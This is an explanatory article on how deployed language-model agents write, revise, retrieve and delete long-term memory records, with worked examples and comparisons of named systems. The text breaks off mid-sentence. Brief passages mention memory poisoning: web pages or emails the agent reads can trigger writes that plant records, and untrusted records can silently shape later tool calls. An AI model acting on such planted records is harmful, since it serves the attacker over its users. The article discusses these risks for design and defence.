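# Continually updated memory in deployed language-model agents: how it works and how it changes their behaviour

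## What an agent's long-term memory is

A language-model agent's long-term memory is a collection of records stored outside the model that persists after a conversation or task ends and supplies text to later ones. For example, a coding assistant can start work on Monday with a note that Friday's fix broke the build. The note changes the model's input without changing the model itself.

A language model takes text as input and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The program running the model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process to produce sentences, code or commands. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and don't change in ordinary use. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) calls language models "stateless", meaning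 that they retain nothing from one call to the next. A chatbot seems to follow a conversation because the program sends the earlier messages back to the model with each new one.

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at one time. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) lists windows of 2,000 to 200,000 tokens for common models as of January 2024. Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, has a window of one million tokens, according to Anthropic's overview of the model. That is about 2,500 pages, based on Anthropic's estimate in *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* that 200,000 tokens is about 500 pages.

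An agent is a language model in a loop with an environment. The model's output names an action, such as running a test or searching a website. The surrounding program uses the matching tool to carry out the action and adds the result to the context, and the model then chooses its next action. By the end of a session, the context may hold useful information, such as which files matter, what the user dislikes, and what failed. The program discards the context when the session ends, so the next session starts with the same weights and none of that information unless something has copied part of it into a file or database.

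### Finding the right record

A memory store that grows for months holds far more than a model should read at once. *Generative Agents*, a 2023 paper, describes a simulation of a small town in which a language model controls 25 characters. The researchers asked one character, Isabella, what she was passionate about. When the prompt included a summary of all her experiences, the model gave a bland answer about collaborations and the cleanliness of a café. Given a few relevant records instead, it answered that she loved planning events and making people feel welcome. This is a single anecdote, but the paper uses it to motivate a design that became common, in which the agent keeps every record and retrieves only those relevant to the current situation.

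Fetching by meaning relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and the model that computes it has learned to place texts of similar meaning close together. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists when one treats them as arrows from the origin. For a query q and a record r it is

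cos(q, r) = (q · r) / (‖q‖ ‖r‖)

The numerator multiplies the matching entries of q and r and adds up the products. The denominator multiplies the lengths of the two arrows, where each length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 for arrows pointing in the same direction, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for arrows pointing in opposite directions. Top-k retrieval computes this score for the records and returns the k highest-scoring ones.

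Suppose a user asks an office assistant, "Which day does the team release software?", and the embedding of that question is (4, 3), an arrow of length 5. The store holds three records, with invented two-number embeddings:

| Record | Written | Embedding | Cosine similarity to the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The team releases software on Thursdays." | March | (3, 4) | (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96 |
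| "After the reorganisation, shipping moved to Mondays." | June | (5, 12) | (20 + 36) / (5 × 13) = 0.86 |
| "The user is allergic to peanuts." | April | (−5, 12) | (−20 + 36) / (5 × 13) = 0.25 |

With k = 1, the search returns the March record, and the assistant answers "Thursday", which has been wrong since June. The search worked as designed. The March record ranks first because it shares more of the question's wording and topic, and cosine similarity measures only that relatedness, not truth or date. With k = 2, the model receives both release records and must work out which one is current. It can tell only if the records include dates or their wording makes the order clear.

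*From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) notes that outdated knowledge can stay highly relevant in meaning after it has become false. Logan (2026) tested this in *Continuum Memory Architectures for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* with 40 scenarios that each stated a fact, corrected it, and then asked for the current state. Similarity search often returned the original statement, even though Logan had added a bonus for recent records. His system won 38 of the 40 comparisons. That margin deserves some caution because a language model did the judging and Logan designed both the test and the winning system, but the failure of the plain search is what the arithmetic predicts.

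Designers therefore add other scores to the cosine. *Generative Agents* sums three scores, each scaled from 0 to 1. Relevance is the cosine similarity. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the record is stored. Recency starts at 1 and shrinks by a factor of 0.995 for every simulated hour since the record was last retrieved, which leaves about 0.43 after a week. Recency would help the June record in the example, but only if nobody had asked about releases lately, because each retrieval of the March record resets its recency to 1. None of the three scores measures whether a record is true.

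### Facts, episodes and procedures

Researchers commonly sort the contents of a store into three kinds, using names from psychology. Factual memory, which most of the literature calls semantic, holds knowledge about the world, the user or the agent itself. Episodic memory holds what happened on particular occasions. Procedural memory holds ways of doing things. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives the example of a user who corrects the date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February. Each correction is an episode, and from them an agent may derive the factual record "user prefers DD/MM/YYYY". Du's example of procedural memory is Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft and saves successful routines as program code to reuse in new tasks.

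Different kinds of memory need to be maintained differently. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) contrasts a claim about how well a training method performs with the experience of being corrected by a user about that method yesterday. The claim should stand until better evidence replaces it, however old it gets, while the experience can fade unless it turns out to belong to a pattern. The paper objects that the framework of Sumers and colleagues, the usual reference for this vocabulary, names these two kinds but gives no rule for treating them differently. Sumers and colleagues do warn that an agent that rewrites its own procedures can easily introduce bugs or subvert what its designers intended, and they rate this as much riskier than adding facts or episodes.

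In practice, the three kinds of memory overlap. Du observes that most agents blend at least two of them, and *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (2026) calls the threefold division a useful idealization even for humans.

### Documents, long contexts and weights

Three other things hold information for a language model, and all of them get confused with a memory store.

Retrieval-augmented generation is a method in which a system searches a document collection for passages related to a question and gives them to the model along with the question. The software can be identical to that of an agent's memory, including the embeddings and the top-k search. But someone else compiles the document collection and the system only reads it, whereas an agent's memory store fills up with what the agent itself has seen and done. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, describe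 the problems this creates. The agent can take in a bad record from an untrusted source, and it has to handle facts that expire and deletion requests that must also reach summaries and other copies. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, accept the distinction but find it becoming less clear, because newer retrieval systems also update what they search, and some systems count as memory in one research community and as document retrieval in another.

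A long context window differs from long-term memory because it empties when the session ends. A developer could save every transcript and paste them all into the next session, but the saved file would already be a crude memory store whose retrieval step returns everything. Whether a more selective store works better has to be tested. Packer and colleagues asked GPT-4 questions about five earlier chat sessions. It answered 32.1% correctly from a summary of those sessions and 92.5% when it could search the full record. This shows that a searchable record beats a lossy summary, but leaves open how it compares with reading the whole transcript. The transcript would probably have fitted in GPT-4's window, since the sessions ran to about a dozen messages each, some 60 in all, and the window held about 140 by the paper's estimate. Du cites a closer comparison from the benchmark MemoryArena. On tasks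 that depended on one another across sessions, completion fell from over 80% to roughly 45% when an agent that managed a memory was replaced with one that had only a long context.

The weights also contain knowledge, which some authors call parametric memory, but nobody can edit it line by line, and changing it takes further training. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, tested the effect of changing the text outside the model while leaving the weights alone. They listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked one model who held each, first with a 2016 copy of Wikipedia to search and then with a 2018 copy. The model correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders with the 2016 copy and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 copy. When the copy and the year did not match,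 accuracy fell to 12% and 4%. Since the weights were the same throughout, swapping the outside text was enough to change most of the model's answers.

### A short history

Neural networks with external memory are older than language-model agents; Du traces them to designs from 2014 and 2015 that learned to read and write numerical slots. The memory used in present-day agents descends from a 2020 paper by Lewis and colleagues, which stored it as plain text that a person can read and edit. Their system never wrote to that text itself, but in 2023 systems began writing their own memories. In *Reflexion*, a model reviews its attempt at a task and stores a short written lesson for later attempts, like "there is no dishwasher in kitchen". A month later, *Generative Agents* kept a running record of everything its characters perceived, plus conclusions that the model drew from those records two or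 three times per simulated day. In October, Packer and colleagues treated the context window like a computer's working memory and an outside database like its disk, and let the model move text between them by issuing commands.

By 2025 and 2026, memory had become a common product feature. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) reports that MemGPT became Letta, a commercial platform. Hu and colleagues cite personalized chatbots, recommender systems and financial research among the uses that depend on stored history. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it advertised that the model uses its own notes to improve its outputs.

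### The loop

Four symbols cover all of these systems. Let M(t) be the memory store at the start of session t, and H(t) the history of that session: the requests, the agent's actions and what came back. A write function U produces the next store:

M(t+1) = U(M(t), H(t))

This is the form that Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, use to study how agents change after deployment. U may simply append the transcript. More often, as Du stresses, it also summarizes, merges duplicates, settles contradictions and deletes. On the other side, a retrieval function R takes the store and the current request q and returns a few records, and the reader G, which is the language model with its fixed weights, turns the request and those records into an answer or action a:

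a = G(q, R(M(t), q))

If a user makes the same request in session 1 and in session 50, G is the same function in both, but R may return different records, so the action may differ. The notation also helps trace a mistake. Either U never stored the fact, R failed to find it, or G received it but used it incorrectly. Zhu and colleagues design their tests to distinguish these failures because each needs a different fix.

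The action a and its result then become part of H(t). U turns H(t) into M(t+1), which R draws from next time, so the records an agent retrieves now shape the records it can retrieve later. *Generative Agents* shows this loop in a town of agents. The researchers gave one agent, Isabella, a single intention at the start, to hold a Valentine's Day party. She invited agents she met, the invitations entered their records, and one of them invited someone else. On the day, five agents came to the café at the right time.

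The same loop carries mistakes forward. An agent that retrieves a flawed past solution tends to produce a similar one, and may then store the result as another example. Du writes that "one bad write can pollute the store for many steps downstream." Ding and colleagues contrast this with an agent that resets after every task, which is comparatively easy to vouch for because little else can go wrong if the current prompt is clean and the current tool calls are authorized. With a persistent store, a preference from months ago can fill in the details of a tool call unnoticed, and cleaning up the current prompt does not remove that record.

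## How the store is updated while the agent is in use

Suppose that on Thursday 4 June a developer tells a coding assistant, "The staging server has moved to a new address. It's been 10.0.9.30 since Monday." A staging server is a machine for testing software before release. The assistant's store already holds a record from March: "The staging server is at 10.0.4.17." Three weeks after the June conversation, the developer starts a new session and asks the assistant to deploy a build for testing. Eight steps determine whether the build reaches the right machine.

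1. Something triggers a write. The developer may have asked the assistant to remember the address, or the program may check every message for facts worth keeping.
2. A language model extracts the fact. A chat message often makes little sense alone ("it's on .30 now"), so the prompt includes earlier messages, and the model produces a record that can stand by itself: "The staging server is at 10.0.9.30."
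3. An embedding model turns the record into a list of numbers.
4. A search with those numbers finds similar records, including the one from March.
5. A fixed rule or a language model compares old and new, and chooses whether to add, change, delete or ignore.
6. The database inserts the new embedding into its index, the data structure that makes searching fast.
7. Three weeks later, the program turns the request to deploy into a query, and the database returns the records with the highest scores.
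8. The reader receives those records with the request and puts an address into the deployment command.

The first six steps are the write path, and the last two are the read path. A mistake at step 5 is hard to notice at step 8 because the old address looks as valid as the new one.

### What triggers a write

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four triggers for updating the store and examines what determines the text saved in each case.

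The simplest way to update the store is through an explicit instruction. When a user says "Remember that the staging server is now at 10.0.9.30", the agent has nothing to judge and stores the content as given.

A standing policy in the system prompt, which holds the developer's fixed instructions, lets the model save information without any such request. The model checks incoming content against the policy and saves whatever seems to satisfy it. Version 2026.3.38 of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, had a policy that amounted to saving relevant or important information. Dash and colleagues call this under-specified. It leaves the model to decide whether a server address, for example, is important.

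Compaction triggers a write to the store when a session grows too long for the context window. In MemGPT, described by Packer and colleagues, the program inserts a warning when the prompt fills, for example, 70% of the window. The model can then copy facts into its working context, a small block of notes that stays in the prompt, or into a searchable archive. At 100%, the program removes perhaps half of the window's contents and has the model merge the removed messages into a running summary. *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (2026) prints a summary prompt of this kind, with the instruction that key facts be "copied exactly where later steps may need them". Exact copying matters for an address, because a summary that reads only "staging server moved" would be accurate but useless for finding the server. MemGPT keeps the removed messages in a database, so an address left out of the summary is still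 stored there.

The remaining trigger is a finished task. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, can turn completed work into a reusable procedure called a skill. It may do this after a new kind of workflow, recovery from an error, a correction by the user or simply a success. Suppose the assistant tries the old address, fails, finds the new one and saves a "deploy to staging" skill with 10.0.9.30 written into one of its steps. The address is now in both the factual record and the skill. When the server moves again, correcting the record won't correct the skill unless the two are linked.

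Dash and colleagues classify memory writes by what triggers them, so a user's request for a skill counts as an explicit instruction. A web page or email that the agent reads can set off any of the four triggers, which gives attackers a way to plant records.

Designers also have to choose when the agent writes to the store. LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, distinguishes writing "in the hot path", before the agent replies, from writing in the background. A memory written in the hot path is available at once, and the program can tell the user about it, but the reply takes longer and the model has to manage memory as well as reply. A background write doesn't slow the reply. It may also wait for the conversation to pause, so that ten quick messages lead to one round of extraction instead of ten. However, if a developer mentions a new address and opens a second session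 a minute later, the record may not exist yet.

### How named systems revise old records

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) divides revision into two steps. A system must first recognise that a new statement concerns a fact already in the store, and then either overwrite the old version or mark it invalid and keep it.

Vector stores commonly use a similarity threshold to make the first choice. If the closest stored embedding is similar enough, the system treats both texts as the same fact. Logan's system merges near-duplicates this way and counts the repetition as reinforcement. But a threshold can misjudge whether two texts are about the same fact. In the staging server example, "The production server is at 10.0.4.18" shares most of its words with the March record but states a different fact, while "Staging's on .30 now" shares hardly any and yet replaces that record. Several systems therefore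 use similarity only to find candidates and have a language model make the comparison.

*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline with two model calls. In the first, the model receives the latest pair of messages, the ten messages before them and a summary of the whole conversation, and extracts facts. For each fact, the system then fetches the ten most similar records, and the model picks one of four operations: ADD a new record, UPDATE an old one with complementary information, DELETE an old one that the new fact contradicts, or NOOP, which changes nothing. Mem0's developers later abandoned this update rule.

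The published pseudocode allows one operation per fact, and its delete branch removes the contradicted record without inserting the new one. Software that followed it literally would delete 10.0.4.17 and leave the store with no staging address. UPDATE doesn't clearly solve this, since that branch replaces a record only if the new fact contains more information, and one address contains as much as another. The released software may not have worked this way, but the example shows that a detail a system diagram would omit can determine what the store retains.

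Extraction also loses information before any revision starts. In tests by Chhikara and colleagues, a language model judged 66.9% of Mem0's answers correct, against 72.9% when the answering model received the entire conversation of about 26,000 tokens. Mem0 was faster, though, with the slowest 5% of its replies taking at least 1.4 seconds, compared with at least 17 seconds for the full conversation.

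In April 2026, the company Mem0 replaced the rule. According to its migration guide, a single model call now extracts facts and only adds them, so 10.0.9.30 is stored alongside 10.0.4.17. Mem0 says it made the change because overwriting had sometimes erased key information from the original fact, and deletion had sometimes removed things that mattered later. An independent code review from May 2026, also titled *Mem0*, found that the software still looks up nearby records, but only to avoid duplicates and create links.

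The guide reports that the release raised the score on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, from 71.4 to 91.6. The same release also redesigned retrieval, so the increase doesn't show that adding memories works better than overwriting them. Mem0 also says that its published scores come from the hosted product, which has optimizations that the open-source version lacks.

*A-MEM* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) borrows from the Zettelkasten, a method of keeping linked index cards. Each note holds the original text, a timestamp, an embedding and links to other notes. A model adds keywords, tags and a short description. When a note arrives, the system finds its nearest neighbours, and the model decides which to link. The model may then rewrite the neighbours' descriptions, keywords and tags. The March note would keep its original text, but its description would change from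 "current staging address" to "former staging address". If the model failed to make that change, only the timestamps would show which note was newer. The paper presents linking and rewriting as separate stages, but *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that the released code does both in one call. The system therefore makes two model calls to write a note and none to read one.

*Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) tracks time in the most detail. It stores each raw message as an "episode" and uses a model to extract entities, such as the staging server, and facts that connect them. These form a graph, with entities as points and facts as the lines between them. Every fact has four timestamps. Two record when the fact started and stopped being true in the world, and two record when the system added it and when it marked it as superseded. A model compares each new fact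 with related old ones. If two facts contradict each other over the same period, the system records that the old one stopped being true when the new one started.

In the example, the March address stops being valid on Monday 1 June, when the server moves, but the system only records this on Thursday 4 June, when the developer mentions it. Keeping both dates helps with tracing errors. If a build went to the wrong machine on Wednesday, the timestamps show that the address was already out of date and that the store could not yet have reflected the move.

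Rasmussen and colleagues pass each fact to the reader together with its validity dates, but Murshed found that the default search in Graphiti, Zep's open-source engine, ignores whether a fact has been invalidated. Keeping everything also takes space. For an average conversation of 26,000 tokens, Chhikara and colleagues measured more than 600,000 tokens in Zep's graph and 7,000 in Mem0's store. They work for Mem0, a competitor of Zep, but a graph that stores summaries at its nodes and facts on its edges could plausibly grow that much. Outright deletion is also harder. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) reports that Graphiti has no operation for deleting everything that matches a query.

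LangMem, LangChain's memory library, lets the developer set the rule for updates. By default, its store manager fetches up to five similar records, gives them to a model with the new messages and applies the changes that the model returns. LangChain's *Memory API Reference* lists settings that allow or forbid insertions and deletions. Deletion is off by default in the function that only generates records and on by default in the function that maintains a store, so a developer who switches from the first to the second without changing this setting gets an agent that can delete records.

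LangChain also describes two ways to organize what the agent knows. A profile is a single document that the model rewrites whenever something changes, and rewriting becomes error-prone as the document grows. A collection consists of many small records, which are easier to write, but the model must find and revise the right one. Some models add too many records to a collection, and others update existing ones too often.

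*Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces ERASE, a method for streams of news articles and conversations. When a text arrives, ERASE retrieves the most similar facts from the store, and a model classifies each one as supported by the text, unaffected by it or made false by it. Each fact has a history of dated truth values, so the March record would gain the entry "false, 4 June". The model then rewrites false facts as true ones where possible, using other facts that still hold. Finally, ERASE adds the new facts from the text.

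The rewriting step is meant to correct even records that the message doesn't mention. Suppose the store also contains "The nightly tests run against 10.0.4.17." ERASE could correct that too, provided the search finds it and the model connects it with the move. But when Li and colleagues tested updates that required this kind of inference, ERASE did only about as well as ordinary retrieval.

In MemGPT, the model reconciles facts itself, without a separate program, by issuing commands that edit its notes. For example, it can replace an old address in its working context with a new one. The working context has a fixed size, and a command that would overfill it returns an error, after which the model can shorten something to make room. The quality of each edit depends on the model's judgment at the time. The original messages stay in the message database, so a later search can still return both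 addresses.

| System | Where the records are | The March record after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 (2025) | Short texts in a vector store | Changed or deleted |
| Mem0 (since April 2026) | Short texts in a vector store, with keyword and entity matching | Unchanged, next to the new record |
| A-MEM | Linked notes with embeddings | Original text unchanged, description possibly rewritten |
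| Zep | A graph database with embeddings and keyword search, plus the raw messages | Invalid from 1 June, but still in the graph |
| LangMem | JSON documents with embedding search | Changed, or deleted if the settings allow it |
| ERASE | Single sentences with embeddings | Marked false or rewritten |
| MemGPT | A text block in the prompt, plus databases outside it | Replaced in the text block, while the old message remains |

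Several designs from 2026 also keep superseded records. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) lists APEX-MEM, which only adds records and resolves conflicts when a query arrives, and TOKI, which resolves contradictions but retains the overridden facts for auditing. Keeping old versions makes a wrong merge reversible. If a model mistakes the production server for the staging server and overwrites its address, the correct address is lost, but someone can restore it if the model only marked the record invalid. However, retrieval must then separate current records from superseded ones on every query.

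### Scoring records at retrieval

The three-part score from *Generative Agents* is still the usual starting point:

score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

The three α's are weights, which the paper sets to 1. Recency is 0.995 raised to the number of hours since the last retrieval.

Suppose that when the request to deploy arrives, three weeks after the developer's message, the March record has a relevance of 0.80 and the new record 0.75. Both have an importance of 0.40, and neither has been retrieved recently. The new record is 504 hours old, so its recency is 0.995⁵⁰⁴, or about 0.08. The March record was last retrieved in April, so its recency is practically zero. The new record therefore ranks first, with a total of 1.23 against 1.20. If the request had come two weeks later, with neither record retrieved in the meantime, the new record's recency would have been about 0.01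 and its total 1.16. The March record would then have ranked first because of its higher relevance, even though nothing about the server had changed.

Logan's comparison system instead multiplies the similarity score by e^(−λΔt), where Δt is the age of the record and λ sets how fast the score decays. Retrieving an outdated record no longer makes it look fresh, but "The user is allergic to peanuts" now loses score at the same rate as a server address, although allergies usually last longer. *Time and Space* (2026) identifies the underlying problem as the timestamps in a stream of memories, which date the records, while answering a query about the present requires knowing the period in which the fact held.

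Other signals help where embeddings are weak, such as in matching exact strings. An embedding model may give 10.0.4.17 and 10.0.9.30 nearly identical vectors. BM25, a standard formula for keyword search, counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight, so a query that contains the exact address finds the record that contains it. Zep uses BM25 and the links in its graph to find additional candidates. In Mem0's open-source version, keyword and entity scores only reorder the results of the embedding search, so they can't recover a record that it missed.

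Mem0 tells developers that "the most relevant, current information surfaces first" when old and new facts are stored side by side. But the three signals its guide lists are similarity of meaning, keywords and entities, and none of these takes account of dates. The model reading the records may still resolve the conflict, since Mem0's 2025 test prompt included timestamps and told the model to prefer the most recent record in a contradiction. In that case, the choice between the two addresses is made at step 8 instead of step 5, and it works only if both records reach step 8.

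### What live updates demand of the database

Comparing a query with every record in a store of 10,000, each with an embedding of 1,024 numbers, takes about ten million multiplications. An ordinary computer does that in milliseconds, so an assistant with a single user may never need a faster method. A service with hundreds of millions of records uses approximate nearest-neighbour search, which finds most of the closest records without checking all of them.

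A common structure for this is the hierarchical navigable small-world graph, or HNSW, which Malkov and Yashunin introduced in 2016. Each embedding is a point with links to some of its near neighbours. A random draw also puts a small share of the points on a second layer above the first, a smaller share on a third, and so on, so links on higher layers tend to span longer distances. A search starts on the top layer and repeatedly moves to the linked point closest to the query. When no linked point is closer than the current one, the search drops to the next layer down. On the bottom layer it follows several promising points at once, because a single path can get stuck at a point that is closer to the query than its neighbours but not the closest overall.

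Inserting a record is easy because it is mostly a search. The database finds the points closest to the new embedding, links the new point to several of them and removes links from any neighbour that now has too many. The rest of the graph does not change.

Deleting is harder because searches for other things may pass through the point for 10.0.4.17, and removing it can cut off records that have nothing to do with servers. A point also typically lists its outgoing links but not the points that link to it, so the database has to find those points before it can repair the gap. Many databases therefore only mark the point as deleted, and searches still pass through it but leave it out of the results. Until the database repairs or rebuilds the graph, marked points take up space and slow searches down as they accumulate, and the embedding of a "deleted" record can still be on the disk.

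FreshDiskANN (Singh et al., 2021) stores a constantly changing index as two graphs, a large one on a solid-state drive and a small one in working memory. New records go into the small graph, and deleted records go onto a list. Each query searches both graphs and drops any result on the list. A background process periodically merges the changes into the large graph. Where a point linked to a deleted record, the process connects it to that record's neighbours, then prunes surplus links but keeps some long ones so that searches can still cross the graph quickly.

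Changing a record's text requires deleting its old embedding from the index and inserting a new one. A-MEM computes a note's embedding from its text, description and tags, so rewriting a few neighbouring notes after one new message can require several replacements. Mem0's add-only rule avoids most of these replacements, but its graph keeps growing.

Even with a fast index, a new record isn't available immediately, because the model calls come first. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) reports that several commercial systems confirm a write before they have finished extracting and indexing the record, so the program gets its confirmation before the record can be retrieved. When Chhikara and colleagues added memories to Zep and searched at once, the answers were often wrong, but the same searches did considerably better several hours later. Mem0's graph version took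 less than a minute at worst. The same caution about competitors applies, and the test dates from early 2025. Still, the design explains the delay, since a system that makes several model calls per message in the background will lag behind the conversation.

Replacing the embedding model causes a different problem, because the new model may arrange the same texts differently. Suppose the old model gave the March record the embedding (3, 4), and the new model rotates every embedding by 90 degrees, so that the same text becomes (−4, 3). The new embeddings work as well as the old ones when compared with each other. But the cosine similarity between the old and new embeddings of this text is (−12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0, so a query embedded with the new model would miss the record it describes if that record still had its old embedding.

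The straightforward remedy is to recompute every stored embedding, which requires the original texts and a lot of computation. In *Query Drift Compensation*, Goswami, Wang and colleagues (2026) correct the query instead. They train an embedding model on one new dataset after another, limit how far its embeddings move, and project each new query back into the old space before searching. In the toy example, that means turning the query back by a right angle. The method significantly improved retrieval without changing the stored embeddings. However, they studied a single model under continued training. Switching to an unrelated model may change the number of entries in each embedding, which would make it impossible to compute a cosine between old and new embeddings.

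### Memory in deployed products

ChatGPT's saved memories are short texts. According to LangChain, the model decides with each user message whether to call a tool named save_memories, which inserts or updates a string. LangChain calls this a hot-path design. Chhikara and colleagues tested the feature in 2025 by pasting in whole conversations and asking for memories with timestamps. Most of the memories had no timestamps, and ChatGPT answered 21.7% of questions about time correctly, against 55.5% for Mem0. Users can view saved memories in the settings and delete them one at a time. Since April 2025 ChatGPT has also drawn on past conversations, so a fact deleted from saved memories may still be available from the chat in which it came up, which has to be deleted separately.

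The memory tool that Anthropic released for developers in September 2025 lets Claude create, read, edit and delete text files in a directory. The developer's own program stores these files. OpenClaw also keeps its memory in text files, written in Markdown, a simple formatting language. Its users can open a file and correct the staging address by hand. A vector index can be added to help find passages, but the files remain the original record.

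Mem0 and Zep sell memory as a service to developers, and both rely on embeddings. Zep's *Context Graph overview* describes a graph of facts, how they change over time and the episodes the system derived them from. Customers of a hosted service don't control the rules for updating memory. Mem0 told its customers that most of them didn't need to do anything, because the add-only algorithm was rolling out automatically to every project. An agent whose memory used to drop old addresses would start to accumulate them, even though its developer had changed nothing.

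A delete button removes only one copy of a fact. After a developer deletes "The staging server is at 10.0.4.17", the address may remain in a saved transcript, a compaction summary, a deployment skill and an index that has only marked the entry as deleted. Research offers less guidance on deletion than on the other steps. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works on agents with persistent state and found more work on accumulating and retrieving that state than on governing, recovering or giving it up.

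## Whether updating a memory counts as learning

An assistant that saves a server's new address will use it from then on, although its language model has not changed. Researchers disagree about whether this is learning. Some of the disagreement is about terminology, because "continual learning" has an older and a newer meaning. The rest is about how much a fixed model can gain from better notes.

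### The older and the newer meaning

In the older sense, continual learning means training one model's weights on a sequence of tasks, so that it learns each new task and can still do the earlier ones. *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues, 2026) calls this in-weight learning. Its main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on later tasks severely reduces performance on earlier ones.

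A toy model with a single weight w shows how this happens. Suppose its error is (w − 1)² on task A and (w − 3)² on task B. Training on A sets w to 1, where the error on A is zero. Training on B then uses only the error on B, so it moves w to 3, and the error on A rises to 4.

A common remedy is to add a penalty for moving w away from its old value. Training on B then minimizes (w − 3)² + λ(w − 1)², where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, w ends at 2 and the error is 1 on both tasks. With λ = 3, w ends at 1.5, and the error is 0.25 on A but 2.25 on B. A stronger penalty protects old abilities better but leaves the model less able to adapt to new tasks, which is known as the stability-plasticity trade-off.

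Real models have billions of weights, so some setting of them may work for both tasks. Elastic weight consolidation is meant to find one by penalizing changes most heavily in the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on questions about anatomy, then biochemistry, then dentistry. Afterwards, it answered 29.4% of the anatomy questions correctly without such a penalty and 30.5% with it.

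In the newer, broader sense, an agent is a continual learner if it undergoes any persistent update during deployment. The update may change its weights, context, memory store or tools, or the program that runs the model. A coding agent that keeps notes in a text file therefore qualifies. How well an agent learns depends on how much useful knowledge or ability it gains from experience, and on whether it can still do what it could do before.

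*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a stricter test, which compares an agent that has its accumulated store with the same agent after a reset. If P is the average score on a set of tasks, the effect of the store at session t is

ΔP(t) = P(with the store M(t)) − P(after a reset)

A positive difference means the stored experience improved the agent's behaviour. If the difference is zero, the paper suggests checking whether the store preserved the information, the search found it, the model used it, and using it helped.

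### A phone number, a procedure and a chess lesson

A saved phone number is a persistent update, so it meets the broader definition. It also passes the comparison with a reset agent if the test includes calling that person, but it changes nothing on any other task. The agent has learned a fact in roughly the sense that a person has a phone number after writing it in an address book.

A saved debugging procedure can help with failures it doesn't describe. Suppose the assistant records, "If a build fails right after a library update, clear the cache before changing any code." The next failure may involve a different library and a different error message, so the model has to infer that the advice still applies. The older definition of learning still excludes this, because the weights haven't changed, and the improvement disappears if someone deletes the record.

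Some skills are hard to put into words. A chess master can write a page of advice on judging positions, but a beginner who keeps that page at hand will not play like a master. If an agent saved the page, the broader definition would count this as continual learning even if the agent played no better. That is a weakness in the definition, and the comparison with a reset agent avoids it. How far a memory store can replace training depends largely on how many of the skills an agent needs are hard to put into words.

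### Whether a store is enough

The case for relying on a memory store has four premises: changing the store changes what the agent does; leaving the weights alone protects the abilities that training produced; people can read records, delete them and give them to a new model; and a capable model can apply records to situations they don't cover. If all four hold, an agent can keep learning without further training.

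*Memento-Skills* (2026) expresses the premise about behaviour as a formula. The probability that an agent takes action a in situation s, with store M, is

π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) · p(a | s, c)

The sum runs over the records c in the store, where μ is the probability that the search selects record c and p is the probability that the model takes action a after reading it. Suppose the store holds one useful record and one irrelevant one. The model acts correctly 90% of the time with the useful record and 40% of the time with the other. If the search picks the useful record 70% of the time, the agent succeeds in 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 75% of cases. Improving the search so that it picks the useful record 90% of the time raises this to 85%, without any change to the model.

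The same arithmetic shows that a useful record contributes nothing if the search never picks it, and that even a perfect search can't lift this agent above 90%, the most the model can achieve with the best record it has. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) adds a case in which a task requires more facts than the search can return. If the agent needs twelve facts and receives ten, it fails even though all twelve are in the store. The paper accepts that a larger context window, compression or better selection can fix this.

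The premise about protecting old abilities rests on real drawbacks of further training. *From RAG to Memory* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2025) points out that repeated fine-tuning, or further training on new data, is expensive and causes forgetting. Methods that edit particular weights often leave related knowledge unchanged. The paper describes retrieval as "non-parametric continual learning" because it leaves the weights unchanged. But protecting the weights doesn't protect everything the agent has learned since training. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, which defends learning through memory, concedes that an old record can become inaccessible when its retrieval rank falls, which it calls "functional forgetting". A record that ranked third among a hundred may rank thirtieth among ten thousand. If the search returns only the top ten, the agent behaves as if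 the record no longer existed.

The practical advantages of text are the least disputed part of the case. Dorovatas and colleagues rate stored text as easy to delete item by item, unlikely to suffer interference between items, and easy to pass to an agent with a different model. Networks that store information in shared weights do worse on all three. But Dorovatas and colleagues also rate raw text as generalizing poorly. And a record that one model can use isn't necessarily useful to another, since a hint brief enough for a strong model may tell a weaker one too little.

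The hardest premise to settle is that a model can use records in situations they don't cover. The main argument of Xu and colleagues is a theorem about new combinations of familiar things. Suppose a law firm uses 100 standard clauses and has its own convention for combining any two of them. That makes 4,950 pairs. An agent has n worked examples in its store and gets those pairs right. On pairs it has not seen, the fixed model reads some of the stored examples and gets at most a share ᾱ right. With N pairs in all, its overall accuracy is at most

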